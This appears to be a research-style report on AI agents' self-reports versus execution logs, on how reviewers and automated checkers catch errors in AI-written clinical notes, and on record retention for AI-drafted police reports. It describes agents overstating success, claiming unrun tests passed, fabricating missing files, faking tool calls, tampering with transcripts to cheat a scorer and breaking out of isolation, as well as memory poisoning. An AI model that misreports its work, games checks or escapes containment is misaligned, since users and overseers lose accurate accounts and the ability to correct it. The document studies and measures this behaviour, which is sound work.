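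## AI agents' reports of their own work, compared with execution logs

Someone who delegates work to an AI agent often sees only the agent's account of it, whereas a clinician who signs a scribe's note was at least present at the consultation. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it open files, run commands or send messages. Most of the evidence about agents' reports comes from coding agents, which write and test software inside a developer's project. The software that runs these agents keeps a log of their actions, which researchers can compare with the agents' reports.

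### Three records of one session

An agent usually writes a plan before acting and a self-report for the user at the end. While it works, an execution log records each tool call, such as opening a file or running a command. The model does not write this log, but a log entry shows only that a command ran, which may not be what the user needed to know.

An execution log is independent of an agent's report only if the agent cannot alter the log. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident in which OpenAI's agents, which were meant to run in isolation, hacked the infrastructure of the AI company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a test. Some of the agents expected a scorer to inspect their transcripts and tried ways of tampering with those transcripts. The evaluation group METR found clear evidence of faked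 tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts.

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared all three records in SWE-chat, a public collection of coding sessions that developers chose to share. The collection contains 5,851 sessions and 355,942 tool calls, and 83% of the sessions used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

### How much of the work a report covers

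On average, a self-report mentioned 9.4% of the actions in the log. The researchers also gave a model only the report, asked it to infer the types of action taken, and scored its list against the log. The average score was 0.202 on a scale from 0 to 1, which they interpret as a reader recovering about a fifth of the log.

Both figures mostly reflect how short the reports are. The median session had 59 actions, the median report made four claims, and the method links each claim to at most one action. Four claims can therefore cover no more than 4/59, or about 7%, of such a log, even if one claim, such as "updated all the handlers", describes a dozen edits. On the second score, four correct claims would get only 2 × 4/(4 + 59) = 0.13 against the same log, and the median session scored 0.14.

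The two figures show that nobody could reconstruct the work from the report, but not that the reports are misleading, since a summary is supposed to leave things out. Omissions are also a weak sign of problems, because the share of actions left out was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code.

### The repair index

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tested whether a report resembles the plan more than the work. They reduced each record to a sequence of action types, such as READ (open or search files), WRITE (edit files) and EXECUTE (run a command). They then measured how much of the report R appears, in the same order, in another record X:

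$$C(R,X) = \frac{\text{LCS}(R,X)}{|R|}$$

LCS is the length of the longest series of steps that both sequences contain in the same order, with gaps allowed, and |R| is the number of steps in the report. The repair index compares the plan P with the log L:

$$\text{Rep} = C(R,P) - C(R,L)$$

It is positive when the report fits the plan better and negative when it fits the log better. Suppose an agent plans five steps and departs from them after the second:

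| Step | Plan | Log |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the settings file (READ) | Read the settings file (READ) |
| 2 | Fix the bug (WRITE) | Fix the bug (WRITE) |
| 3 | Run the tests (EXECUTE) | Search for the same bug elsewhere (READ) |
| 4 | Update the user guide (WRITE) | Read the user guide (READ) |
| 5 | Commit the change (EXECUTE) | Update the user guide (WRITE) |

The agent then reports that it read the settings file, fixed the bug, ran the tests and updated the guide, which gives the sequence READ, WRITE, EXECUTE, WRITE. All four steps appear in that order in the plan, so C(R,P) = 4/4 = 1. The log contains only three of them, so C(R,L) = 3/4. The index is 1 − 0.75 = +0.25. If the agent had correctly reported the search instead of the tests, the sequence would be READ, WRITE, READ, WRITE. All four steps would match the log and three would match the plan, so the index would be 0.75 − 1 = −0.25.

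In the 2,327 sessions that had all three records, the median index was exactly zero and 38.7% of sessions had a positive index, so reports do not generally favour the plan. But the index rose as execution departed from the plan (correlation 0.55). The median was below zero in sessions that followed the plan exactly and above zero in those that departed furthest.

Part of this trend follows from the definitions. If an agent carries out every planned step in order, the log contains the whole plan. The report then shares with the log everything it shares with the plan, so the index can be positive only if the agent departs from its plan. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that controlling for the lengths of the three records barely changed the result, but this control does not remove the effect of the definitions. Pairing each plan and log with a report from a different session would show how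 much of the trend the definitions alone produce.

The finding is still what one would expect if something like prior override happened in self-reports. The plan creates an expectation of how the session will end, although it is not strictly a prior, because the agent wrote it during the session. A less troubling possibility is that agents organise their reports around the user's request, which the plan also follows.

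### What agents claim that the log does not support

In several hand-checked examples from the same study, agents reported steps that do not appear in their logs. One agent reported that all tests passed, though it had only searched the test files and never run them. Another reported creating a pull request (a proposal to merge changes into a project), but its log contained only commands for inspecting earlier work.

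Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked a sample of 435 work reports from SWE-chat against the conversation and tool records that came before them. They found that 162 reports (37.24%) contained at least one claim that was false or went further than the records allowed, and 57 contained three or more. The true share could be higher, because some claims could not be settled from the records.

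The classification of errors is based on a separate set of cases in which a user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted the mistake. The table shows the results for 339 claims. The shares add up to more than 100% because some claims belong to two categories.

| Category | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | The agent reported "Done" after 225 tests passed, but it had sent the work to the wrong copy of the project |
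| Misreported observations | 13.3% | The agent counted 14 pending tasks when there were 10 |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | The agent blamed one audio component for a silence that it had not traced |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | The agent reported a fix as live and healthy, but the health check was for the previous version |

Few of these reports were entirely made up. The 225 tests passed and the health check succeeded, but neither established what the agent claimed. The 69.3% figure is probably too high for reports in general, because users discover a broken fix as soon as they try it but may not notice a wrong count. Resolving a challenged claim took a median of three further user turns and about six minutes of recorded agent activity. The averages were higher, at 4.3 turns and 12.7 minutes, because a few cases took much longer.

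User complaints also suggest that agents misreport their work. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen et al., 2026) examined 20,574 sessions, including most of SWE-chat, and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. In 22.58% of them, the agent had reported its own work inaccurately. Between February 2025 and April 2026, these episodes became less common overall, but the share involving inaccurate reports grew. Agents seem to have improved faster at programming than at describing what they did.

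*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) identified 6,623 failures in 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents. In 10.3% of these failures, the agent had misreported its own actions, making this the fourth most common of 23 kinds of failure. One user discovered that an agent had reported updating all 15 files but had left one unchanged. These figures are a poor measure of how often the failure happens, because people can only post about what they notice. When the researchers asked 73 experienced users about each kind of failure, the kinds rated most serious were also rated hardest to notice.

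### Checking a report against the log

Few people will read a log of 59 actions, let alone several hundred, so researchers have tried to automate comparing agents' reports with their logs. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used a model to judge whether the log supported each claim that simple matching rules could not settle. A human coder then checked 99 of its verdicts. The model had accepted 67% of these claims, while the coder accepted 36%. The model accepted 37 claims that the coder rejected, and rejected only seven that the coder accepted. The researchers therefore drew no conclusion from the model's estimate that 35.3% of all claims lacked support.

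Yang and colleagues got much better results from FaithDetector, which runs on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It receives the complete report and the trajectory (the conversation and tool records leading up to the report), breaks the report into claims, and checks each one using questions based on the four categories. On 2,356 claims from 409 reports, it reached a macro-F1 of 93.06%, the average of its F1 scores on faithful and unfaithful claims. The same model scored 80.42% when the researchers simply asked it to find any unfaithful claims.

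| | FaithDetector | Simple request |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims it caught | 87.0% | 59.7% |
| Alarms that were correct | 90.9% | 78.8% |

FaithDetector is sometimes too strict. In one case, an agent reported that installing software had created a file, which the installation command normally does. FaithDetector flagged the claim because the agent had not looked for the file afterwards. Both studies used SWE-chat, but their results are not directly comparable, because the failed checker handled only the claims that the rules had left over and was given a list of candidate actions. Yang and colleagues also warn that their annotations may share errors with the detector. The 93% therefore measures agreement with their own annotations, and using a different standard can change such figures a great deal, as the reviews of clinical notes showed.

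A user could also ignore the self-report and have other software write the account from the log. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that divides the user's goal into separate requirements and tracks whether the agent met each one. A model proposes entries for the account, and fixed rules reject any that don't point to a place in the log. The method separates what the agent wrote from what its tools returned. If an agent wrote "the tests should now pass" and moved on, the account would show that the claim was supported only by the agent's own statement. In the paper's evaluation, people and AI judges rated explanations built this way as more faithful than those from a model that was just asked to explain the log.

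### Why the errors favour success

When agents misreport their own work, they mostly overstate how much they finished. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a test in which coding agents build or improve other agents, agents claimed that the work was complete in all nine unsupported final reports. The records contradicted none of the 21 reports in which agents admitted partial completion or failure. Simple carelessness would sometimes produce the opposite error, with an agent reporting a finished task as unfinished.

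One explanation for reports of passing tests that never ran is that the agent writes the ending it expects. The final message of a coding session usually announces success, and the agent can take the details from its plan. This explanation also fits a result from another setting. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined customer-service and personal-assistant agents that claimed success when the database showed they had failed, and found these claims were more common on easier tasks, where success is the usual result.

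Training may also reward an agent for appearing to succeed. After a model has learned to predict text, developers train it further by scoring its attempts at tasks. If the scorer relies on the final message, a convincing claim of success scores as high as finished work. OpenAI attributes its o3 model's false claims about its own actions to this kind of scoring. The company responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding admissions of failure.

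Smyth and colleagues asked agents running on twelve later models, including three from OpenAI, to review every file in a collection. The agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of those incomplete reviews, the agent claimed to have finished, and in another 27.5% it did not mention the gap. OpenAI's models did one or the other in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews, so OpenAI's remedy either did not last or did not carry over to this kind of task. The researchers designed the reviews to be demanding, so these rates are probably higher than in everyday use. Agents that wrongly claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the planted defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that opened every file.

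The same experiment provides the best evidence on whether agents misreport their work because of lost context, meaning that the record of the work is no longer available to the model. Each collection of files was small enough to fit in the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, so running out of room does not explain why agents skipped files. It is also unlikely to explain the false reports, although a model can overlook something in a long text that it still has. In the developer complaints, Tang and colleagues attributed only 4.3% of all episodes to lost context.

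Deception would mean that the agent misleads the user on purpose. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) provides the strongest evidence for this. It tested agents on tasks that broken tools or missing files made impossible. In several logs, the agent's search returned "No results found!" but the agent gave a definite answer anyway. In the worst cases, the agent wrote a medical record or policy report itself, saved it under the missing file's name, and analysed it as if it had downloaded it. Forgetting cannot easily explain this, since the agent took several steps to hide that the file was missing.

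But even a fabricated file does not establish intent to mislead, because an agent might produce one simply because it was trained to deliver a finished product. Xu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *MCAIR*, study the same behaviour and define it only as a mismatch between the report and the log. They trained a simple classifier on the internal states of three small open models to predict such mismatches while the agent was still working. When the classifier predicted one, their software prompted the agent to check its progress against its own history, which reduced false completion reports by 40.6% on average.

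The classifier may partly have learned to recognise that something had gone wrong in the task, rather than that the report was false, because all the false reports in its training data came from impossible tasks, while many of the accurate ones came from tasks that worked normally. Its success therefore does not establish that the models "knew" their reports were false. The self-check's success does show that the agent often still had the evidence for an accurate report and had not used it.

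Advani reports that agents claimed success in 45% of failed airline tasks and 47% of failed retail tasks, but in only 3% of failed telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check whether the problem was fixed. This result also fits more than one explanation. A deceptive agent would lie less to a customer who can check, but an agent that writes what it expects would also make fewer errors, because it would learn from the customer's replies that the fix had failed. Other differences between the tasks could also explain the gap.

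The data can therefore rule out lost context as the only cause, but cannot distinguish among the other three explanations. The logs show that a report is wrong but not why, and Tang and colleagues could not determine the cause in 48.17% of cases of inaccurate reporting. Expectation and reward are also hard to tell apart in principle, because training by reward is one way a model learns what a report normally contains.

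To test the effect of expectation, researchers could keep the log fixed and change the plan, much as Huber and Waibel changed a speech recogniser's word list while leaving the audio alone. If the report moved towards the new plan, expectation would be the cause. To test the effect of reward, they could train two copies of a model, one with a scorer that reads only the final report and one with a scorer that checks the log. A model would show evidence of deception if it changed its report depending on whether the reader could check it, but answered correctly when asked directly what it had done.

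### When the next reader is another agent

Agents also write summaries for one another. When a task outgrows the context window, the agent condenses its work into a note, and a new session continues from it. An agent may also divide a job among subagents and combine their reports. Anthropic acknowledges in its documentation for Claude Opus 5, cited by Smyth and colleagues, that the model can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them. Any mistake in a note or report becomes part of the evidence that the receiving agent works from.

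*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) used 56 small text games with hidden rules to measure what is lost when agents pass on what they have learned. In one version, a single agent played eight rounds and kept its whole history. In the other, eight agents played one round each, and each left a note of at most 300 characters for the next. All six models tested did worse with notes. After eight rounds, the agents using notes had learned about as much as the single agent had after roughly two and a half to four rounds.

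On the games with the greatest losses, Liu kept the 300-character limit but let each writer read the log of every earlier round as well as the previous note. This recovered 82% of the loss for GPT-6 Astra and 70% for GPT-6.1 Sol, but only 40% for the weaker GPT-5.6 Terra. Most of the loss for the two stronger models therefore came from summarising summaries rather than from the limit, within which the games' designers could state all the rules. Asking the writers to mark what they had verified, or to keep a list of open questions, made little difference.

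Only 4% to 6% of the facts in later notes were false for these two stronger models, but the false statements often persisted. The next note repeated a false statement 49% of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 60% with GPT-6.1 Sol, and corrected it only 20% and 16% of the time. Liu connects the results to a theory that when each person learns only from the one before, the message drifts towards what everyone already expected. The experiment is a weak test of this because the games used made-up words to limit the models' expectations. Ordinary projects are full of familiar names and routines, which leave more room for such drift.

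In other studies, researchers planted errors in an agent's stored memory and tracked the effects. *MemDoctor* (2026) reports that altering a stored fact raised the failure rate on later questions by 43 percentage points, that 80% of the altered facts remained in memory at the end of the conversation, and that 97% of the wrong answers cited them. A reader who checked such an answer against its citation would find that they agreed. The failure rate rose by 68 points when the altered entry was the only evidence, but by 10 when other records or saved images still supported the right answer. The test covered only 20 scenes and one model, but this difference is large.

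In tests of two small models, *When Errors Become Memories* (2026) found that planted false entries about a user's plans changed the later questions in a conversation, while false entries about preferences mostly stayed in memory without affecting the questions.

Memory notes can also turn a suggestion into a decision, as the minutes of the library meeting did. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used conversations in which an assistant proposed a standing arrangement, such as declining sales pitches without asking, and the user either accepted or moved on without answering. With one common memory system, an agent based on Qwen later acted on ignored proposals 26% of the time. When the researchers also gave it the text of the proposals, without showing whether the user had accepted them, the figure rose to 53%.

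*The Memory Trap* (2026) gives an example of an error in an agent's notes affecting a later, unrelated task. A user asked an agent to delete some test results and told it to go ahead without checking. The agent saved a general note that the user did not want to confirm actions. Later, someone asked it to cancel a care visit because the patient's son would be there. Without the note, Claude Sonnet 4.6 pointed out in all ten runs that the visit included eye drops and that there was no record of the son being trained to give them. With the note, it cancelled the visit in all ten runs without mentioning the problem.

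The researchers chose this case as an illustration, so it does not show how often such omissions happen. The saved note left out that the permission covered only one deletion, and a later session that had only the note could not discover this. Liu recommends keeping the full log outside the agent's working context and giving it to whichever agent writes the next summary. The log takes up storage but none of the working agent's context, and the summarizing agent can check what the user actually said.

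## How well people and other models catch the errors

The usual reassurance about AI-generated records is that a person reviews each one and can correct errors before anyone relies on it. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* reports that clinicians considered their scribe safe as long as they examined every note before submitting it. Because the clinicians audited their own notes, the study could not count the errors they missed. Better evidence is scarce. Yesil (2026), in *AI scribes cut paperwork but hide dangerous errors*, describes a review of 52 scribe studies, of which only four were randomised trials and few formally checked accuracy.

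### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer can catch an error by comparing the record with its source, remembering the event, or noticing something odd in the text. Comparison takes time and works only if someone has kept the source. Memory helps only people who were present, and it fades. A reviewer can notice odd text without the source or any memory of the event, but invented details rarely look odd when the writing is fluent.

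A presentation published by the National Academies describes a patient who had serious side effects from tacrolimus, a drug that suppresses the immune system. The decision was to stop the drug, but the scribe wrote "Continue tacrolimus." The drug is the right one and the instruction is common, so only someone who remembered the visit would be likely to question the note.

### Experiments that counted what reviewers missed

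To measure detection, researchers need to know beforehand which errors a draft contains. Biro and colleagues (2025) asked 20 primary care doctors to review AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four drafts contained a factual error or a potentially harmful omission. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the doctors missed 66.6% of the faulty drafts on average, and only one doctor dealt with all four. epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) adds that doctors submitted 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unchanged. Ninety percent of the doctors agreed that the drafts were trustworthy.

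The experiment was a simulation, so the doctors had no memory of the patients to draw on. Four errors are also too few to estimate precisely how often doctors miss them. The experiment shows that doctors miss errors in review, but without a comparison group it can't show that AI drafting makes review worse. Doctors might miss just as many errors in drafts written by a colleague.

Reviewers do better when they have the source open and know what to look for. *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes software that marks likely errors in medical summaries. Three clinicians were asked to find important facts that a summary had left out, and in 38 reviews without the software's help, they found 50.4% of the omissions. GPT-5 had decided which omissions counted, using a human-written summary as a guide, so some of the omissions they didn't report may be facts they thought unimportant.

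In another 37 reviews, the software highlighted source sentences that were probably missing from the summary. Together, the clinicians and the software identified 79.0% of the omissions, including those the software highlighted but the clinician ignored. The clinicians' own detection rose only to 60.3%, an increase that could be due to chance. Editing reduced omissions by similar amounts with and without the software, according to an automated check. Clinicians also edited unsupported sentences about as often whether or not the software had marked them. The highlighting therefore brought more errors to the clinicians' attention, but there is no good evidence that it improved the finished summaries.

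The most favourable results come from people whose whole task is to find errors. For *RadMatch (2026)*, four radiologists marked errors in radiology reports without knowing how many the researchers had planted:

| Errors planted in the report | Average number of errors marked per reading |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 |
| 1–2 | 1.3 |
| 3–4 | 2.7 |
| 5–7 | 4.2 |

These counts suggest that the radiologists found most of the planted errors, although some of the errors they marked may not have been planted. The gap between the two counts grew as the number of planted errors rose, so a report may still contain mistakes after a reviewer has corrected two. The researchers intended every planted error to be clinically significant, but the radiologists judged 71% of the hallucinations insignificant.

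### Time and attention

In the experiment by Bedi and colleagues, clinicians took about 11 minutes to review each summary, with or without the software. Some of the summaries covered hospital stays, so reviewing a GP's note as carefully would take less time, but probably still more than the two or three minutes a scribe saves.

Even drafts that nobody uses take time to read. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined the computer logs of 75 health professionals in New York and found that they used 19.4% of the AI drafts. The system drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that nobody answered. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes an analysis of 146,000 conversations between patients and their doctors. The drafts in that analysis often missed clinical context and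 could add editing work, according to Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026).

These results show that clinicians do not accept everything a model writes, but discarding an unhelpful draft is easier than finding one false statement in a helpful one. In the experiment by Biro and colleagues, doctors mostly liked the drafts they failed to correct.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with less checking than it needs. Medical Economics (2026) quotes a 2025 warning from Australia's health-care safety commission that clinicians are susceptible to it when they use AI scribes. The article argues that a better scribe makes the problem worse, because clinicians trust it more and check each note less. This is plausible, since reviewers have priors too. Someone who has approved 50 correct notes in a row reasonably expects the next one to be correct,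 which makes an error in it easier to miss.

However, the article offers no measurements to support its argument. The experiments above did not follow reviewers over months of use, so they cannot show whether attention falls. A hospital could find out by planting an error in a few drafts each month, counting how many its clinicians correct, and removing any they miss before the notes enter the record.

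### Why omissions are harder to look for

A reviewer can check an allergy stated in a note by searching the transcript for support. If the note omits an allergy, the reviewer has nothing to search for and has to read the whole transcript, decide which facts belong in the note, and then check that the note includes each one.

Bedi and colleagues measured how much text a reviewer has to read when their software marks possible errors in summaries of medical records. They set the software to miss no more than 15% of omissions on average, and to miss an unsupported sentence in no more than 15% of documents. On a set of hospital discharge records, it had to mark about 8 sentences per summary as possibly unsupported. To meet the target for omissions, it had to show the reviewer about 236 sentences of the source, or 66% of the record. For short consultations, it had to show 15 sentences, or 29%.

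Fluent writing makes errors harder to catch. Topaz, a researcher quoted by The Hospitalist, warns that AI scribes fill gaps with "plausible-sounding language, which can mask omissions", and that a note with something missing still reads coherently.

The little direct evidence available does not show that people miss more omissions than false statements, although one would expect them to, given the reasoning above. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, report that the doctors tested by Biro and colleagues caught roughly a quarter to a third of each kind of error. Perhaps few of the doctors compared the drafts with the patients' records at all, in which case the ease of searching for support would make no difference.

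### Checking each claim against the source

An automated checker can compare a record with its source when people lack the time. A model receives the source and each claim in the record, and judges whether the claim is faithful to the source. *FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a checker that also explains each verdict, which helps a reviewer find the disputed passage. The paper compares this checker with general-purpose models.

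Accuracy at catching errors depends on the model and the material. Across 12 sets of claims, GPT-4o averaged 76.1 out of 100, while DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged 84.4 when it reasoned before answering. On summaries of meetings, GPT-4o scored 76.9 and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 91.4. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

The best reported result in medicine comes from Chung and colleagues (2026), cited by Fox and colleagues. A checker with access to the patient's record agreed with clinicians on 93.2% of the statements in AI-written summaries of hospital stays. But high overall agreement doesn't show that a checker catches errors. If 95% of the statements were correct, a checker that approved everything would agree with clinicians 95% of the time and catch no errors. Buyers therefore need to know what share of the false statements a checker caught, which FaithDetector's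 developers reported for agents' accounts of their work.

Even perfect agreement would cover only what the summary contains, not what it leaves out.

### AI judges and missing facts

Many developers instead have an AI judge read the source and the whole record and report any problems. To test whether judges notice omissions, Fox and colleagues built 500 pairs of clinical notes, each a correct note and a copy with one error. In 298 pairs they removed a fact, and in 202 they added or altered one. They tried eight versions of a judge on 495 of the pairs. The versions differed in whether the judge had to look for missing information, whether it gave a verdict or a score, and whether it answered once or eight times.

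They measured how often a judge gave the faulty note a lower score s than the correct one, with ties counting as half:

$$D = P(s_{\text{faulty}} < s_{\text{correct}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(s_{\text{faulty}} = s_{\text{correct}})$$

A judge that guessed would score 0.5. The eight versions scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered content but only between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions. Two of the versions showed the same gap with a Gemini model as the judge.

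In everyday use, the judge has to decide whether to flag a single note with no correct copy to compare it with. The table shows two of the eight versions and two methods that worked better.

| Checker | D, added or altered content | D, omissions | Notes with an omission that it flagged | Correct notes that it flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge giving a score, eight answers | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% |
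| Judge answering yes or no, eight answers | 0.869 | 0.591 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Software that checks each fact separately | 0.661 | 0.795 | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| Single prompt that lists the facts first | 0.978 | 0.670 | 36.9% | 6.2% |

The yes-or-no judge flags many notes with omissions, but it also flags about a third of the correct ones, so its warnings carry little information. Rewording the instructions did not solve the problem. Composo, the researchers' company, uses a judge whose instructions say omissions are not errors. Deleting that line did not improve detection, and telling the judge to report omissions raised D only to 0.556.

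According to Fox and colleagues, the gap arises because the model can compare an added sentence with the transcript, but an omission leaves no text to compare. The two better methods supply that text by listing the facts in the transcript, then looking for each one in the note. In the software version, the model that makes the list never receives the note, and the software raises a flag only if a critical fact is absent. The flag names the missing fact, such as an allergy to clindamycin, whereas the single prompt gives only a low score.

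The test may favour methods that list facts, because the researchers built it by listing facts. In partial response, they cite a physician who judged ten notes on which the software and the best ordinary judge disagreed, and sided with the software every time. But the physician is one of the authors, and in six of the ten notes the software had correctly named the fact the researchers had removed. More persuasively, a simple fact-listing method with different prompts and a different model for making the list also ranked omissions well.

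Even the better methods miss most omissions, and they do worst when the missing fact appears elsewhere in the note. When a scribe left an examination finding out of the "Examination" section but mentioned it in the conclusion, the software version never flagged the omission, and the single prompt flagged it in only 7% of cases.

The results also changed on real notes from the three commercial scribes. The software flagged 51.7% of notes with a verified omission and 22.4% of notes in which the earlier review had found no errors. The single prompt flagged 85.1% and 44.2%, respectively. Some of the flags on notes with no known errors were probably right, because real notes leave out more than the test notes did. An organisation that buys a checker should still use its own notes to set the checker's threshold.

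Software can also give a clinician a short list of possible omissions to accept or reject. In *OmitEHR (2026)*, two clinicians judged the ten most likely omissions that the software proposed for each of 25 AI-written hospital summaries. At least one clinician confirmed 56.4% of the proposals, and both confirmed 28.4%. For a system built on an AI judge, the figures were 33.2% and 6.8%. In 24 of the 25 summaries, the software found at least one omission that both clinicians confirmed, but the test does not show how many omissions the software missed.

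### Confidence scores as a warning

Reading a model's own confidence requires no source at all. The simplest measure uses the probabilities that the model gave its tokens. Another, semantic entropy, asks the model the same question several times and groups the answers by meaning:

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

Here p_k is the share of answers with meaning k. If ten answers all mean the same thing, H is zero and the model appears certain.

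Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Semantics*, tested both measures on seven sets of questions and documents. For between 39% and 99% of the questions a model got wrong, depending on the set, its answers all had the same meaning, so semantic entropy gave no warning. The highest figure was for summaries of financial texts. Token probabilities exposed some of these errors, but in 21% to 56% of these single-meaning errors, across the sets, the model was more confident than it typically was when it was right. The measures also suited different tasks. When GPT-5.4 read handwritten cheques, a score based on token probabilities ranked a wrong reading as less certain than a right one about 81% of the time, while standard semantic entropy did no better than chance.

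Prior override is particularly likely to escape both measures, because a strong prior makes the model give the same wrong answer confidently and repeatedly. In the rare drug example, the recogniser gave the wrong name a probability of 87%. Ten independent samples would all contain that name about 25% of the time (0.87 to the tenth power). If a stronger prior raised the probability to 99%, all ten would contain it about 90% of the time.

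The evidence on how well invented speech can be caught is limited and mixed. Aparin and colleagues found that Whisper often assigns high token probabilities to invented text, but Koenecke and colleagues exposed many inventions by comparing repeated runs. Neither study measured what share of invented speech a confidence score would flag.

### When people and checkers miss the same errors

A second check is most useful when it catches errors the first one missed, but both can miss the same error for several reasons. If a note reads "no known allergies" although nobody asked, the model that wrote it, the model that checks it and the clinician who signs it may all accept the phrase because it looks normal. The checks may also share a faulty source. If a transcript contains "cetirizine" where the doctor said "Cetraben", a checker that compares the note with the transcript will approve the wrong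 drug, even if its model is very different from the scribe's. It would need the recording to catch the mistake.

Results from Fox and colleagues suggest that different checking methods can miss many of the same consultations. On 112 consultations, the fact-checking software raised no flag for 53 and the single prompt raised none for 35. Both missed 28, compared with about 17 (53 × 35 / 112) if their misses had been independent. Some of this overlap probably arose because certain omissions are hard for any method to find and some consultations supplied more faulty notes than others.

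Bedi and colleagues simulated another kind of overlap. Their software uses one model to label errors when setting its threshold and another to find errors in use. When they altered the labels so that the labelling model made the same mistakes as the checking model, the share of documents with an unmarked invention rose above the 15% target, to 16% or 17% on two collections and 27% on a third.

An example with assumed numbers shows what overlap costs. Suppose scribes write 1,000 notes, 300 of them contain an error, and reviewers catch 60% of the faulty notes. They correct 180, and 120 faulty notes go into the record with a signature. Now add a checker that, tested alone, catches 150 of the 300. If q is the share of the reviewers' misses that the checker catches, the number of faulty signed notes is

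$$300 \times (1 - 0.6) \times (1 - q)$$

| Assumed situation | Reviewers' misses that the checker catches | Faulty notes that remain |
|---|---|---|
| No checker | – | 120 |
| Checker's misses are independent of the reviewers' | 60 of 120 | 60 |
| Misses partly coincide | 24 of 120 | 96 |
| Checker misses everything that the reviewers missed | 0 of 120 | 120 |

The checker has the same 50% detection rate in the last three rows, so a buyer cannot tell which row applies from a vendor's test of the checker alone. To find out, the buyer would have to run the checker on notes that clinicians have already reviewed and signed, and have someone compare its flags with the recordings.

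The figures in the table also depend on somebody acting on every correct flag and on reviewers staying as careful as before. If reviewers relied on the checker and their own detection rate fell from 60% to 20%, 300 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 120 faulty notes would remain even with an independent checker, the same number as when reviewers work without one. False alarms make it harder to keep reviewers attentive. At the 6.2% rate from the test notes, the checker would wrongly flag about 43 of the 700 correct notes. At the 44.2% rate from real notes, it would wrongly flag about 309, about twice as many as the faulty notes it caught, which would give clinicians reason to dismiss its warnings.

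## Keeping the sources: retention, disclosure and rules of evidence

An error that reviewers and checkers miss can still come to light later, when a patient complains or a case goes to court. Whether investigators can then check the record against its sources depends on what the organisation kept. Police reports are the clearest example, because the question of what to keep has already led to a public dispute and new laws.

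### What an investigator needs

Suppose an AI-drafted police report states that a man admitted pushing his brother, and the man denies it. On the body-camera recording, he says "yeah" several times while the officer repeats the brother's complaint. He may have been agreeing, or only showing that he was listening. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group, asks how report-writing software would treat such a "yeah". The table shows how five kinds of material would help settle the dispute.

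| Material | What it lets an investigator establish | What goes missing without it |
|---|---|---|
| Original recording | Whether the man's words amount to an admission | Any check on the report except people's memories |
| Unedited model draft | Whether the software or the officer wrote "admitted" | The means to trace the error or count the software's mistakes |
| Record of edits | Who changed the text, and when | Evidence that anyone corrected the draft |
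| Model version | Whether other reports may contain the same mistake | The means to repeat the test with the same software |
| Named person | Who has to explain the report | Anyone to question about it |

Only the recording shows what the man said. If the draft and the signed report both contain the admission, their agreement proves little, because the report was based on the draft. But the recording cannot show whether the software or the officer introduced the error. That distinction matters beyond this case if the same software has written thousands of other reports.

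The model version matters because vendors update their products. When Koenecke and colleagues retested an updated Whisper, most of the invented text they had found was gone. An investigator who ran a disputed recording through the current version could easily conclude that the software had never been at fault.

A signature identifies someone who is accountable for the text, but it is weak evidence that the text is correct, because reviewers often miss errors.

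### How Draft One turns audio into a narrative

Draft One is a report-writing product from Axon, a US company that also makes body cameras. Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) describes the process:

1. When an officer stops recording, the audio uploads automatically and software transcribes it.
2. The officer selects one or more recordings and enters the type of incident, the severity of any charge, and whether there was an arrest.
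3. Draft One suggests details that the transcript may lack, and the officer can type or dictate them.
4. A language model combines the transcript and the officer's additions into a narrative of roughly 200 to 800 words.
5. The officer edits the draft, types their name under a statement, and submits the text or pastes it into the department's own records system.

Because the model works from sound, it cannot include anything that nobody said aloud, unless the officer adds it. Axon therefore advises officers to describe what they observe while recording. In the Daily Press article *Police departments weigh using AI to write drafts of officers’ reports* (2026), an assistant police chief in Portage, Michigan, says this habit makes reports more accurate. Describing events aloud also puts the officer's interpretation into the audio. If an officer says that a man is reaching for something, the transcript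 will contain that claim whether or not the video supports it.

When the audio lacks a necessary detail, Draft One writes a bracketed prompt that begins with "INSERT", and an officer cannot submit a report that still contains one. This is a sensible defence against prior override because it gives the model an alternative to guessing. However, it only helps when the model treats the detail as missing, so a wrong but plausible word in the transcript would not trigger a prompt.

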